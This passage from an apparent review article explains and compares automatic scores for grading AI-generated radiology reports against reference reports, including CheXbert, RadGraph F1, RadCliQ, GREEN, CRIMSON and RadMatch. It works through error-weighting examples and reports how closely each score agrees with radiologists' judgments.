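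Another version of the score compares embeddings instead of labels. CheXbert condenses each report into a single embedding before labeling it, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) define it this way in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, as does ReXrank's code, though the team's 2022 preprint describes comparing lists of 14 labels. An embedding can preserve details that the labels lose. But CheXbert wasn't trained to distinguish left from right, and a similarity of 0.7 doesn't show which finding is wrong.

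CheXbert also learned from American reports, and may do less well on reports from other countries. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own test reports. The research team built another labeler with DeepSeek, a large language model, and calculated F1-14 and F1-5 with both labelers.

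### RadGraph's entities and relations

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) designed *RadGraph* to keep details that a 14-item checklist discards. It turns a report into a graph whose points are words or short phrases (entities) and whose arrows are the relations between them. An entity is either anatomy, such as "lung", or an observation, such as "effusion". Each observation is labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. In "no pneumothorax", the word "no" isn't an entity, but it makes "pneumothorax" definitely absent.

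There are three types of relation:

| Relation | Links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | Two observations, or two anatomy terms | "small" → "effusion" |
| Located At | An observation to anatomy | "effusion" → "pleural" |
| Suggestive Of | One observation to another inferred from it | "opacity" → "pneumonia" |

Three radiologists marked up 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in this way, with one radiologist for each report. They identified 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, and Jain and colleagues trained a language model on the results so that it could parse new reports automatically. (In Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, in *RadGraph-XL*, a later team extended the approach to CT and MRI, with 2,300 annotated reports.)

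Two radiologists independently annotated the same 100 reports, half from MIMIC-CXR and half from CheXpert. On the MIMIC-CXR half, kappa was 0.974 for entities and 0.841 for relations. On the CheXpert half, it was 0.829 for entities but only 0.397 for relations. The radiologists were interpreting the grammar of the reports, not X-rays. In "bands of coarse linear opacity", one of them linked "bands", "coarse" and "linear" directly to "opacity", while the other linked each word to the next in a chain. The two graphs have different relations, even though the phrase means the same either way.

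The trained model's relations matched the radiologists' with an F1 of 0.82 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.73 on CheXpert, compared with 0.95 and 0.75 between radiologists. On MIMIC-CXR, the model was least reliable where radiologists hedged or drew conclusions, with an F1 of 0.70 for uncertain observations (against 0.97 for anatomy) and 0.69 for the Suggestive Of relation.

Jain and colleagues built RadGraph to extract information from reports, and Yu and colleagues later turned it into a score for grading them. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how the score is calculated. A program parses both reports. Two entities match if they have the same words and label. Two relations match if they have the same type and the entities at both ends match. The program calculates F1 separately for entities and relations, and RadGraph F1 is the average of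 the two.

The relations help distinguish reports that use the same words in different combinations. If the reference has "left effusion" and "right pneumothorax" and the candidate has "right effusion" and "left pneumothorax", every entity matches but no relation does, so the score is 0.5.

Xu and colleagues caution that later versions of RadGraph F1 use different matching rules, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

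### The effusion example, worked by hand

RadGraph would plausibly find five entities in "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." It would label "small" and "effusion" as observations that are definitely present, "left" and "pleural" as anatomy, and "pneumothorax" as an observation that is definitely absent. It would also find three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "effusion" is located at "pleural", and "left" modifies "pleural".

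When "right" replaces "left", four of the five entities and two of the three relations still match. Both reports have the same number of each, so entity F1 is 4/5 and relation F1 is 2/3. RadGraph F1 is the average of the two, (0.80 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.73.

The table compares that candidate with four others, using the same kind of parse.

| Candidate | Compared with the reference | BLEU-2 | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | RadGraph F1 |
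|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." | False pneumothorax | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | Wrong side | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Small effusion on the left. No pneumothorax." | Same meaning | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| "A little fluid around the left lung. No pneumothorax." | Same meaning | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
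| "No pneumothorax." | Effusion left out | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Both correct paraphrases score lower than both candidates with a wrong finding. "A little fluid around the left lung" scores barely higher than leaving the fluid out, because "left" and "pneumothorax" are the only entities it shares with the reference. The false pneumothorax gets the highest score, although it is probably the most dangerous mistake in the table, since a doctor who believed it might put a tube into the patient's chest. The mistake lowers the score so little because "pneumothorax" isn't linked to anything else, so all three relations still match the reference.

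CheXbert would do better on some of these. It should give the paraphrases the same labels as the reference, provided it classifies fluid around the lung as an effusion. It would also mark the false pneumothorax as a mismatch, and would miss only the error about which side the finding is on.

Real reports are longer, and their scores are much lower than most of those in the table. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models, and the best average RadGraph F1 on the MIMIC-CXR test reports was 0.273. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a model averaged 0.25 over 3,000 studies, which the paper attributes partly to the strictness of the score and to terse, template-like reference reports. Both errors and differences in wording lower the score, and it doesn't separate them, so an average of 0.25 doesn't mean that three-quarters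 of the findings were wrong.

### RadCliQ: predicting a radiologist's error count

Yu and colleagues had people count errors in candidate reports, then looked for a formula that would predict the counts. They took 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR and matched each with four candidates from elsewhere in the collection, all written by radiologists rather than AI models. The four candidates were the reports that scored highest against the reference on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, respectively.

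Six radiologists compared the resulting 200 pairs of reports, which now form the public ReXVal set. They counted false findings, omissions, wrong locations and wrong severities. They also counted cases where only one of the two reports made a particular comparison with an earlier scan. They recorded clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each category.

RadCliQ is a linear regression fitted to these counts, which means that it adds up the automatic scores using whichever weights best predict the radiologists' numbers. In the 2022 preprint, the formula was

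predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

with both scores measured in standard deviations from their average. A candidate with average scores would have 1.642 predicted errors, and one that was a standard deviation better on both would have 0.557. Word overlap thus counted for slightly more than clinical content. The formula explained about 42% of the variation in error counts among the same 200 reports that the team had used to fit it.

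The journal version, published in 2023, adds BERTScore and CheXbert similarity to the formula. Reviews use the same name for both versions. *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes the formula with two components, while *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes the one with four. ReXrank's code uses the four-component version under the name RadCliQ-v1.

The regression in the preprint predicts the total number of errors, so it gives a missed tumor and a trivial error the same weight, even though the radiologists had separated the significant errors from the rest.

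The reports used to build RadCliQ also differ from the ones it now grades. Yu and colleagues warn that their candidate reports were all fairly close to the reference and may not represent reports that differ from it a lot, as AI drafts often do. Their radiologists compared impressions, while most models on ReXrank write only findings. RadCliQ's weights might still work well enough for those reports, but that can't be confirmed from the original 200 pairs.

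### One report as the whole truth

All these scores treat the reference report as correct and complete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate may therefore lose marks for valid observations or wording that the reference lacks. No program given only the two texts can distinguish a false finding from a true one that the radiologist missed.

CheXbert F1 also counts a finding as absent when the report doesn't mention it. It reduces the four labels to "present" and "absent", so a blank counts the same as an explicit "no fracture". Most absences are blanks. In the 190,460 CheXpert reports, the old labeler found 1,960 that ruled out a fracture and 180,648 that didn't mention one. For an enlarged heart, it found 7,809 negatives and 152,667 blanks. If the radiologist saw an enlarged heart but left it out of the report, a candidate that mentions it would get a false positive.

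RadGraph F1 treats unmentioned findings differently, but no more fairly. If a candidate report matches the reference except for an added "No fracture", it contains an entity that the reference lacks, and the score in the effusion example falls from 1 to about 0.95. Radiologists differ in how many normal findings they list, so a model can lose marks for following a different reporting practice from the reference.

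The scores also don't account for how dangerous an error is. BLEU weights every word equally, and RadGraph F1 does the same with entities. In F1-14 with micro averaging, a missed pneumothorax has the same weight as an unmentioned pacemaker. With macro averaging, a miss lowers the score more if the condition is rare, whether or not it is dangerous. Some newer scores, including several that use LLM judges, are designed to identify errors and weight them by severity.

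Equal weighting also rewards models for routine sentences about healthy chests. Zhang and colleagues tested the 24 models on 10,000 studies from 67 American sites. MoERad-IU had the best overall RadCliQ score, 1.018 (inverted so that higher is better). But it scored 2.061 on normal studies and only 0.755 on abnormal ones, where MedVersa led with 0.856. Most models did better on normal studies. Healthy chests may be easier to interpret, but normal reports also tend to use standard phrases that are easy to match.

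### The scores still in use in 2026

In May 2026, ReXrank's scoring code calculated BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ. It also calculated RaTEScore, which allows for synonyms and gives more weight to diagnostically important terms, and GREEN, an LLM judge. It didn't calculate CheXbert F1, but the demo page for *RadEval*, a toolkit that gathers these scores, still offered it in June.

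ReXrank publishes all seven scores but ranks models by RadCliQ. A lower RadCliQ is better, so the code averages it over all reports and divides 1 by the result. This stretches the differences between good models and shrinks those between bad ones. On the public IU X-ray collection, Zhang and colleagues give inverted scores of 1.922 for MoERad-IU and 1.460 for MedVersa, a gap of 0.46. Two models near the bottom scored 0.913 and 0.486, a gap of 0.43. On the original scale, the first gap is about 0.16 and the second about 0.96, nearly six times as large.

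The ranking of models also depends on the score used. Zhang and colleagues ranked their models by FineRadScore, which uses an LLM to correct a report line by line and rate the severity of its errors. MoERad-IU came eighth by this score, though it came first on IU X-ray by RadCliQ.

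## Counting errors and weighting them by clinical harm

Radiologists classified one another's errors by seriousness long before anyone graded AI-written reports. Hospitals use such schemes to review their staff and to decide which results need a phone call, and researchers have adapted them to score candidate reports. Many researchers now have the errors classified by LLM judges, which are large language models prompted or trained to grade a report. Any scheme that weights errors requires a person or a model to decide how much each one matters, and radiologists agree less about that than about whether the error exists.

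### RADPEER

A RADPEER reviewer who agrees with the original report gives it a 1. Otherwise, the score has a number and a letter, which the American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines. The number is 2 if the mistake was understandable and 3 if a radiologist should get it right most of the time. The letter is "a" if the mistake is unlikely to be clinically significant and "b" if it is likely to be. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER User Instructions* give examples of each:

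| Score | Mistake | Likely to matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Understandable | No | A 5 mm pneumothorax at the top of the lung on a poor-quality portable X-ray |
| 2b | Understandable | Yes | A subtle or early lung cancer, seen on CT only in retrospect |
| 3a | Avoidable | No | Free air in the abdomen the day after abdominal surgery |
| 3b | Avoidable | Yes | A newborn's skin fold mistaken for a pneumothorax, after which a doctor inserts a chest tube |

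The number in each score rates the radiologist's performance, and the letter rates the significance of the error for the patient. Departments are supposed to send scores of 2b, 3a and 3b to a committee, so an obvious but harmless mistake (3a) gets a second look and a subtle harmless one (2a) does not. That is reasonable for reviewing staff, but only the letter is much use for grading an AI draft by harm. Reviewers have little beyond the listed examples to help them decide what counts as "significant", and some of those are debatable. The list puts a 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT under 3a, though many doctors would want to investigate it.

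In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialist radiologists used RADPEER to score the same 25 cases from a hospital's file of discrepancies. Kappa was 0.11, and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scores to whether a case would go to further review. In 20 of the cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy. Agreement in daily use is probably higher, because the file excludes routine cases on which everyone would agree, but an AI draft's mistakes are also disputed cases of this kind.

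### Tiers of urgency

The College also sorts findings by how soon the referring doctor needs to hear about them. Its working group's report, *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), has three categories, for findings that need a decision within minutes, hours or days. Boland, Duszak and Larson, in *Communication of Actionable Information*, give tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest, as an example of a finding the doctor must hear about almost immediately. An unexpected bowel obstruction can wait hours and a suspected cancer can wait days.

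The working group drew up a list for each category but did not think any list could be definitive. The American College of Radiology's practice parameter also relies on the radiologist's judgment, calling for special communication of unexpected findings that the radiologist "reasonably believes" are significant.

In *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports* (Visser, de Vries and Kors, 2020), two radiologists applied the lists to 1,000 reports from a Rotterdam hospital. They chose the same category, or agreed that none applied, for 81% of the reports, with a kappa of 0.616. Most disagreements were by one category. Of the 40 larger ones, 26 arose because the radiologists disagreed about whether the patient's doctors already knew of the finding.

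Urgency is also an imperfect measure of harm. A suspected cancer is in the slowest category because a few days' delay rarely makes much difference. But a report that omits the cancer can delay the diagnosis by months, as happened to Tracey. Researchers who weight errors by these categories will tend to underrate omissions of slow but deadly diseases.

### ReXVal's six error types and FineRadScore's four levels

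For ReXVal, Yu and colleagues used six error types: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with an earlier scan that are absent from the reference report, and omitted comparisons. The six radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors of each type but, as *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out, didn't explain their counts, so readers can't tell which statements they considered significant.

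The radiologists also had to decide where one error ended and the next began. If the reference report describes a moderate effusion on the left and the candidate describes a small one on the right, a radiologist could count a wrong location and a wrong severity, an omission and a false finding, or a single error. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *GREEN* that pairs of the six radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. The closest pair differed by about 0.5 and the furthest pair by nearly 1.4.

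*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses four levels of severity: not actionable, actionable but not urgent, urgent, and emergent. The levels come from *ReFiSco* (Tian, Hartung and colleagues, 2023), in which four radiologists corrected chest X-ray reports line by line while looking at the images. The radiologists didn't know whether a person or a model had written each report.

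FineRadScore uses an LLM to compare the candidate report with the reference report, without the image. The LLM lists the fewest line-by-line corrections that would turn the candidate into the reference and rates the severity of each error corrected. Huang and colleagues number the severity levels from 1 to 4 and either add up the numbers or take the highest.

With a sum, one emergent error counts the same as four that no doctor would act on. With a maximum, a report with four emergent errors gets the same score as a report with one. Radiologists only put the levels in order, and the four-to-one ratio comes from the numbering. With this numbering, a sum can penalize a paraphrase almost as much as an emergent error, which adds 4 points. When the candidate only paraphrased the reference report, FineRadScore with Claude 3 Opus still made an average of 3.5 corrections, which add up to at least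 3.5 points even though most were non-actionable.

### GREEN and RadFact

GREEN automates the ReXVal radiologists' task. Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports, then trained a smaller, open model on its answers so that hospitals could grade reports without sending patient data to an outside company. The model counts the findings that match, along with the significant and insignificant errors of each of the six types, and writes a short explanation of the errors. The score is

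GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches. A candidate with four matched findings and one significant error gets 4/5, or 0.8, regardless of how many insignificant errors it has. The boundary between significant and insignificant therefore has a large effect on the score, and the model learned it from GPT-4's answers.

Matched findings also offset serious errors. A report that misses a tension pneumothorax but gets nine other findings right scores 0.9 on GREEN. This is a bigger problem when researchers use GREEN as a training reward.

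RadFact does not assess the clinical significance of errors. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) developed it in *MAIRA-2* to test a report-writing model from Microsoft. An LLM checks whether each sentence in one report is entailed by the other, meaning that the sentence must be true if the other report is. Logical precision is the share of sentences in the candidate report that the reference report entails, and logical recall is the share in the reference report that the candidate entails.

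Suppose the reference report is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the candidate is "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Both of the candidate's sentences follow from the reference report, so precision is 100%. But the candidate omits "small", so only one of the reference report's two sentences follows from it, and recall is 50%.

RadFact checks the AI-written report against the reference report and vice versa, which separates unsupported statements from omissions. But it has no error types or weights, so omitting a pneumothorax lowers recall by the same amount as omitting a sentence about normal bones.

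### CRIMSON's severity weights

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, argue that two classes of error are too few, and that nobody can judge significance without knowing about the patient. Their LLM judge, built on GPT-5.2, can take the patient's age and the indication into account. It lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each a weight, following guidelines developed with chest radiologists:

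| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable, but worth recording | 0.25 | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck) |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear in the spine |

It ignores normal findings, because radiologists differ in how many they mention.

A matched finding of weight w earns a credit of w × w/(w + e), where e is 0.5 for each significant mistake of detail, such as the wrong side. If C is the total credit, F the total weight of the false findings and W the total weight of the findings in the reference report, the score is

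S = (C − F) / W

Omissions earn no credit. Suppose the reference report has a tension pneumothorax and a moderate effusion, so W is 1.5:

| Candidate report | C | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings, but the effusion is on the wrong side | 1 + 0.25 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Only the effusion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Only the effusion, plus a false consolidation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If S is negative, the program replaces it with −(F − C)/(1 + F − C), which approaches −1 but never reaches it. If W is 0, the candidate scores 1 unless it has false findings with nonzero weight, which make its score negative.

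A report that describes a sick patient as completely normal scores 0. Baharoon and colleagues chose this baseline because they assume that a radiologist starts from a normal template and adds the abnormal findings. A draft with a negative score would probably take more effort to correct than the template. But this reasoning is about editing time, and the weights are about clinical importance. A false tension pneumothorax is a more serious error than a false cervical rib, but it takes no longer to delete.

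The formula also penalizes a false finding as much as an omission of the same weight, but the average radiologist in the study by Chan and colleagues behaved as if a missed pneumonia were almost seven times as bad as a false alarm.

### RadMatch, step by step

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) divides the judge's work into three steps and stores the result of each, so a radiologist can trace every error to the statements it is based on.

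First, an LLM reads each report separately and extracts its findings, including normal ones. It then puts each finding in one of four tiers adapted from the College's categories: critical, urgent, notable or routine.

Next, the LLM matches findings about the same thing, even if the reports disagree about it. "Moderate pulmonary edema" matches "no pulmonary edema", so the contradiction counts as one error. A finding can have several matches, so "bilateral effusions" in one report can match separate right and left effusions in the other.

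In the grading step, fixed rules and the LLM compare matched findings on ten attributes, including side, severity and certainty. A difference that would change the patient's management counts as an error, but a smaller one usually doesn't. An abnormal finding that appears only in the candidate report counts as an error. A finding that appears only in the reference report also counts, unless it is a routine normal statement that some radiologists would leave out.

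An error in a matched finding takes the highest tier among the findings involved. If the reference report has edema, which is urgent, and the candidate says "No pulmonary edema," the error is urgent, even though the candidate's statement is routine in itself. The error is also urgent if the candidate turns a routine finding into an urgent one. RadMatch's main score is the number of errors in the top three tiers.

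Corbière and colleagues give an example in which the doctor wanted to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs:

| Reference report | Candidate report | Result | Tier | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | – | Omission | Critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Contradiction | Urgent | Yes |
| – | Right middle lobe pneumonia | False finding | Urgent | Yes |
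| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Minor difference | Notable | No |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Match | Notable | No |
| Stable wear in the spine | Worsening wear in the spine | Contradiction | Routine | No |

The candidate has three significant errors. The tiers determine which errors count, but each of those adds one to the total. A missed tension pneumothorax therefore counts the same as a missed 7 mm gallbladder polyp, which is in the notable tier. However, RadMatch calculates separate precision and recall for critical and urgent findings.

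The boundary between routine and notable is also where radiologists have the most trouble. To test judges like RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues had an LLM rewrite CT reports and insert errors that were all meant to be significant. Two radiologists read each of the 300 altered reports. Of the errors they recorded, they rated only 29% as significant. Tau-b between radiologists was 0.69 for the total number of errors but 0.40 for the number of significant ones.

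### One serious miss against three trivial errors

Suppose report A misses a tension pneumothorax but is otherwise perfect. Report B describes the pneumothorax correctly but makes three trivial errors. It omits some wear in the spine, calls a small effusion "tiny" and mentions a cervical rib that isn't there. A plain count ranks A higher because it has one error and B has three.

If each trivial error has a weight of 1 and the missed pneumothorax has a weight of w, A's total is w and B's is 3, so B has the lower total when w is above 3. A radiologist who sets w at 2 prefers A, which totals 2 to B's 3. Another who sets w at 10 prefers B, because A now totals 10. The two radiologists rank the reports in opposite orders even though they agree about every error in both.

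The automatic schemes would probably grade these errors as follows, if their LLMs classified them sensibly:

| Scheme | A | B | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 3 | A |
| FineRadScore, sum | 4 | 3 | B |
| FineRadScore, maximum | 4 | 1 | B |
| GREEN, significant errors | 1 | 0 | B |
| CRIMSON, weight of errors | 1 | 0.25 | B |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 1 | 0 | B |

All the weighted schemes rank B above A, but the FineRadScore sum does so by only one point. Two more trivial errors in B would put A ahead, even though A's patient could die without treatment and B's would come to no harm.

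Weights have to be much larger when researchers average scores over many reports, because dangerous misses are rare and trivial errors are common. Suppose that in 100 reports, model X misses two tension pneumothoraxes and makes 50 trivial errors, while model Y misses one and makes 100 trivial errors. If each missed tension pneumothorax counts as w trivial errors, X's total is 2w + 50 and Y's is w + 100, so Y has the lower, better total only if w is above 50. At the weight of 10 that the radiologist chose, X does better, with 70 to Y's 110, although it misses twice as many tension pneumothoraxes. The radiologist might not be happy with that result if they chose 10 while thinking about single reports.

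### Whose weights should count?

The weights in these schemes come from radiologists or from language models. The radiologist who checks an AI draft, the doctor who ordered the scan and the patient could each reasonably want different weights.

For the radiologist, much of the burden of an error is the time it takes to correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the number of wrong lines indicates editing time, and that severity indicates the effect on the patient's health. Some absurd errors are quick to fix. In tests by Corbière and colleagues, a CT model called Merlin described a hysterectomy in 86% of cases where the reference report mentioned a prostate. A radiologist would probably spot that at once, but might not notice an omission, because nothing in the draft points to it. If a radiologist checks every draft, the weight of an error should therefore depend on both the harm it would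 do and how likely the radiologist is to miss it.

The referring doctor sees only the finished report but often has other evidence. If a patient has a fever and a cough, the doctor may treat pneumonia even if the report doesn't mention it. But if the report misses an unexpected lung nodule, the doctor has no other reason to look for it. False findings also take up the doctor's time, since someone has to order the follow-up scan and explain it to the patient.

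The patient bears most of the harm, and patients differ in what they would accept. One might accept several unnecessary scans to avoid a missed cancer, while a frail patient who would refuse cancer treatment might not want any unnecessary scans. Patients also increasingly read their own reports. Boland and colleagues warn that patients and their families may be critical of even minor errors, many of which come from speech-recognition software. An error that a doctor would ignore could frighten a patient or make them distrust the rest of the report.

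It is probably best to have doctors estimate what an error will lead to, such as a month's delay in treatment or an unnecessary biopsy, since they can predict this better than patients can. Patients should be the main judges of how bad those outcomes are. Editing time matters too, but it falls mostly on the hospital and is easier to understand as a separate figure.

Even the doctors' part is largely guesswork at present. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a study from Saudi Arabia, avoids the term "clinical significance" because establishing it would require data on the patients' later outcomes, and counts recommendations for follow-up instead. Knowing the outcome doesn't always settle the question either, as the dispute over Tracey's delayed diagnosis shows.

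### How the indication changes the weight

The same omission can be serious for one patient and trivial for another. In RadMatch, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for an embolism, because the report leaves the doctor's question unanswered. If nobody suspected an embolism, the statement is routine and leaving it out isn't an error. CRIMSON gives calcium in the aorta a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old, because it is expected at that age, but may give it a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

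Two American College of Radiology documents classify free air in the abdomen differently because its importance depends on the clinical context. The College's practice parameter lists it among findings that may need urgent treatment, since it can come from a perforated bowel. The RADPEER examples classify it as unlikely to matter the day after abdominal surgery, when some air is normal.

In Rotterdam, the two radiologists settled on 325 reports with actionable findings. One of them then reviewed those reports again with the clinical context in mind and decided that 230 did not need special communication. Visser and colleagues give the example of a patient with suspected pneumonia who turns out to have it. The doctor expects this result, so the radiologist doesn't need to call. If the doctor suspected a pneumothorax and the X-ray suggests pneumonia, the radiologist should call.

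But a finding that doesn't need a phone call still needs to be in the report. If the doctor asked about pneumonia and the patient has it, leaving it out is a serious omission. The doctor's question makes a written answer more necessary, even though it makes a phone call less so. A grading scheme that copied the rules for phone calls would therefore give too little weight to the findings the doctor asked about.

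Grading by indication also depends on what the referring doctor wrote on the request. *The rules of actionable reporting* notes that the information on radiology requests is often inadequate. If the doctor wrote only "chest pain", neither a radiologist nor an LLM can be sure which omissions matter most.

### One total or several counts

The main argument for a single total is that people have to make choices. A hospital can buy only one or two systems, a leaderboard needs an order, and many training methods need a single number to maximize. Anyone who chooses between two models that make different kinds of errors is implicitly weighting those errors, even without calculating a total. Publishing the weights at least lets other people object to them.

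Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scalar Scores* that a significant error and a harmless difference can lower a single score by the same amount. They prefer a judge that labels each discrepancy as significant or insignificant, though most of the LLMs they tested too often labeled harmless differences as significant.

A total error count can also obscure the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the template made fewer significant errors per report than the model. The template misses every abnormality but never invents one, while most of the models invented significant findings more often than they correctly reported them.

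The template wins because an omission and a false finding each count as one error. Suppose a model correctly reports one significant abnormality for every two false findings it makes. It would beat the template if an omission counted more than twice as much as a false finding. Many doctors would probably accept that weighting for a dangerous disease, but they might prefer the template for a minor one.

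A sensible compromise is to publish separate counts of serious omissions, serious false findings and minor errors, and then calculate totals with several sets of weights. If one model does better on every count, the weights don't affect the ranking. Otherwise, researchers can report the weight at which the ranking changes, which was 3 for reports A and B and 50 for models X and Y. A hospital may find it easier to decide whether a missed pneumothorax is worse than 50 trivial errors than to agree on an exact weight. The counts would still depend on who decided which errors were serious.

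## How closely automatic scores agree with radiologists

Researchers test an automatic score by having radiologists grade a set of candidate reports and then checking whether the score ranks them similarly, usually with Kendall's tau-b. The best scores now have a tau-b of about 0.8 on ReXVal, the most widely used set, but a much lower one on most other sets. Even on ReXVal, a program that only counts words gets 0.59.

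### What the ReXVal radiologists compared

For ReXVal, Yu and colleagues drew 50 reference reports at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR. They paired each with four candidates from the training portion, choosing the reports on other patients that scored highest against it on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. They wanted close matches because radiologists would struggle to count the differences between two reports with little in common.

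The six radiologists worked from the two texts, without the X-ray. According to Corbière and colleagues, they counted an average of 1.64 errors per candidate report, of which 1.17 were clinically significant.

A score's agreement with the radiologists depends on which candidates are scored. Baharoon and colleagues calculated tau-b separately for the four groups of 50 candidates, using significant errors only. BLEU's tau-b was 0.52 on the candidates selected using BLEU, but 0.13 on those selected using RadGraph F1. With 50 reports in each group, these figures are imprecise, but the gap is another reason for caution about applying ReXVal results to AI drafts.

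### Error counts predict error counts

The table gives tau-b for three sets of chest X-ray reports, as Corbière and colleagues list it.

| Score | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
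| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 |

RadCliQ had an advantage on ReXVal, since Yu and colleagues fitted it to those same 200 reports.

RadMatch leads GREEN on ReXVal mostly because it is a count of errors, like the radiologists' totals, while GREEN is a fraction. When Ostmeier and colleagues added up all the errors that GREEN's model had listed, tau-b rose from 0.63 to 0.79, the same as RadMatch's. Corbière and colleagues gave RadMatch's LLM a single prompt asking for the number of significant errors, and its counts reached a tau-b of 0.81. On ReXVal, RadMatch's three steps therefore don't bring the total any closer to the radiologists' than a single prompt does.

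The same thing probably explains much of the gap on RadEvalExpert, which Xu and colleagues released with their RadEval toolkit. It has 208 reference reports (148 findings sections and 60 impressions), each with candidates from three AI models. These candidates are much worse than ReXVal's, averaging 4.67 errors, 3.94 of them significant. GREEN had the highest tau-b of the nine scores that Xu and colleagues tried, at only 0.18. Reports that scored higher on CheXbert's labels had a slight tendency to contain more errors. Yet among candidates for the same study, CheXbert tracked omissions well (0.50), perhaps because leaving out a disease usually changes a label.

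Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, tested four existing LLM judges and a new one of their own, VERT. VERT has an LLM count errors as GREEN does, and also asks it for an overall score. They used two sets of reports. One was the findings sections of RadEvalExpert, where radiologists had counted errors. The other was RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and has an expert's overall score from 0 to 5 for each candidate. These are the results with GPT-4.1 mini as the LLM:

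| Score | RadEvalExpert findings, error counts | RaTE-Eval, overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN's errors, added up | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| RadFact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.14 |

GREEN's total error count gave the best match to radiologists' error counts but nearly the worst match to their overall scores. VERT, which produces an overall score, did best where the radiologists had given one.

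RadPref has both kinds of judgment for the same reports. Baharoon and colleagues took 100 reference reports with two candidates each, and had three chest radiologists rate every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference) and mark its errors. RadMatch agrees more closely than CRIMSON with the radiologists' error counts, as the first table shows. On the difference between the two candidates' ratings, the two metrics tie at 0.64, but CRIMSON has the higher Pearson correlation (0.82 to 0.76), which reflects the size of the differences as well as their order. RadMatch has a disadvantage here because it counts in whole numbers, and it gave both candidates the same count in 26 of the 100 cases.

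Which score agrees best with radiologists therefore depends on the judgment being predicted, and a team should decide on that judgment before choosing a score. A radiologist's preference between two drafts is arguably closer to what a hospital cares about than an error count, but there is little evidence on preferences. Ostmeier and colleagues had two radiologists choose between pairs of AI-written reports while looking at the X-ray, and dropped the cases where the two disagreed. GREEN's score matched their choice 62% of the time and its error count matched 57% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size.

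A score can rank reports correctly and still miscount their errors. Most of the LLM judges that Bologna and colleagues tested counted too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had found more. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch counts 2.18 significant errors per report, little more than half the radiologists' 3.94. Its count also depends on which LLM it uses. It finds 1.62 errors per ReXVal report with GPT-4.1 and 1.41 with Claude Opus 5.5, although tau-b is almost the same for both.

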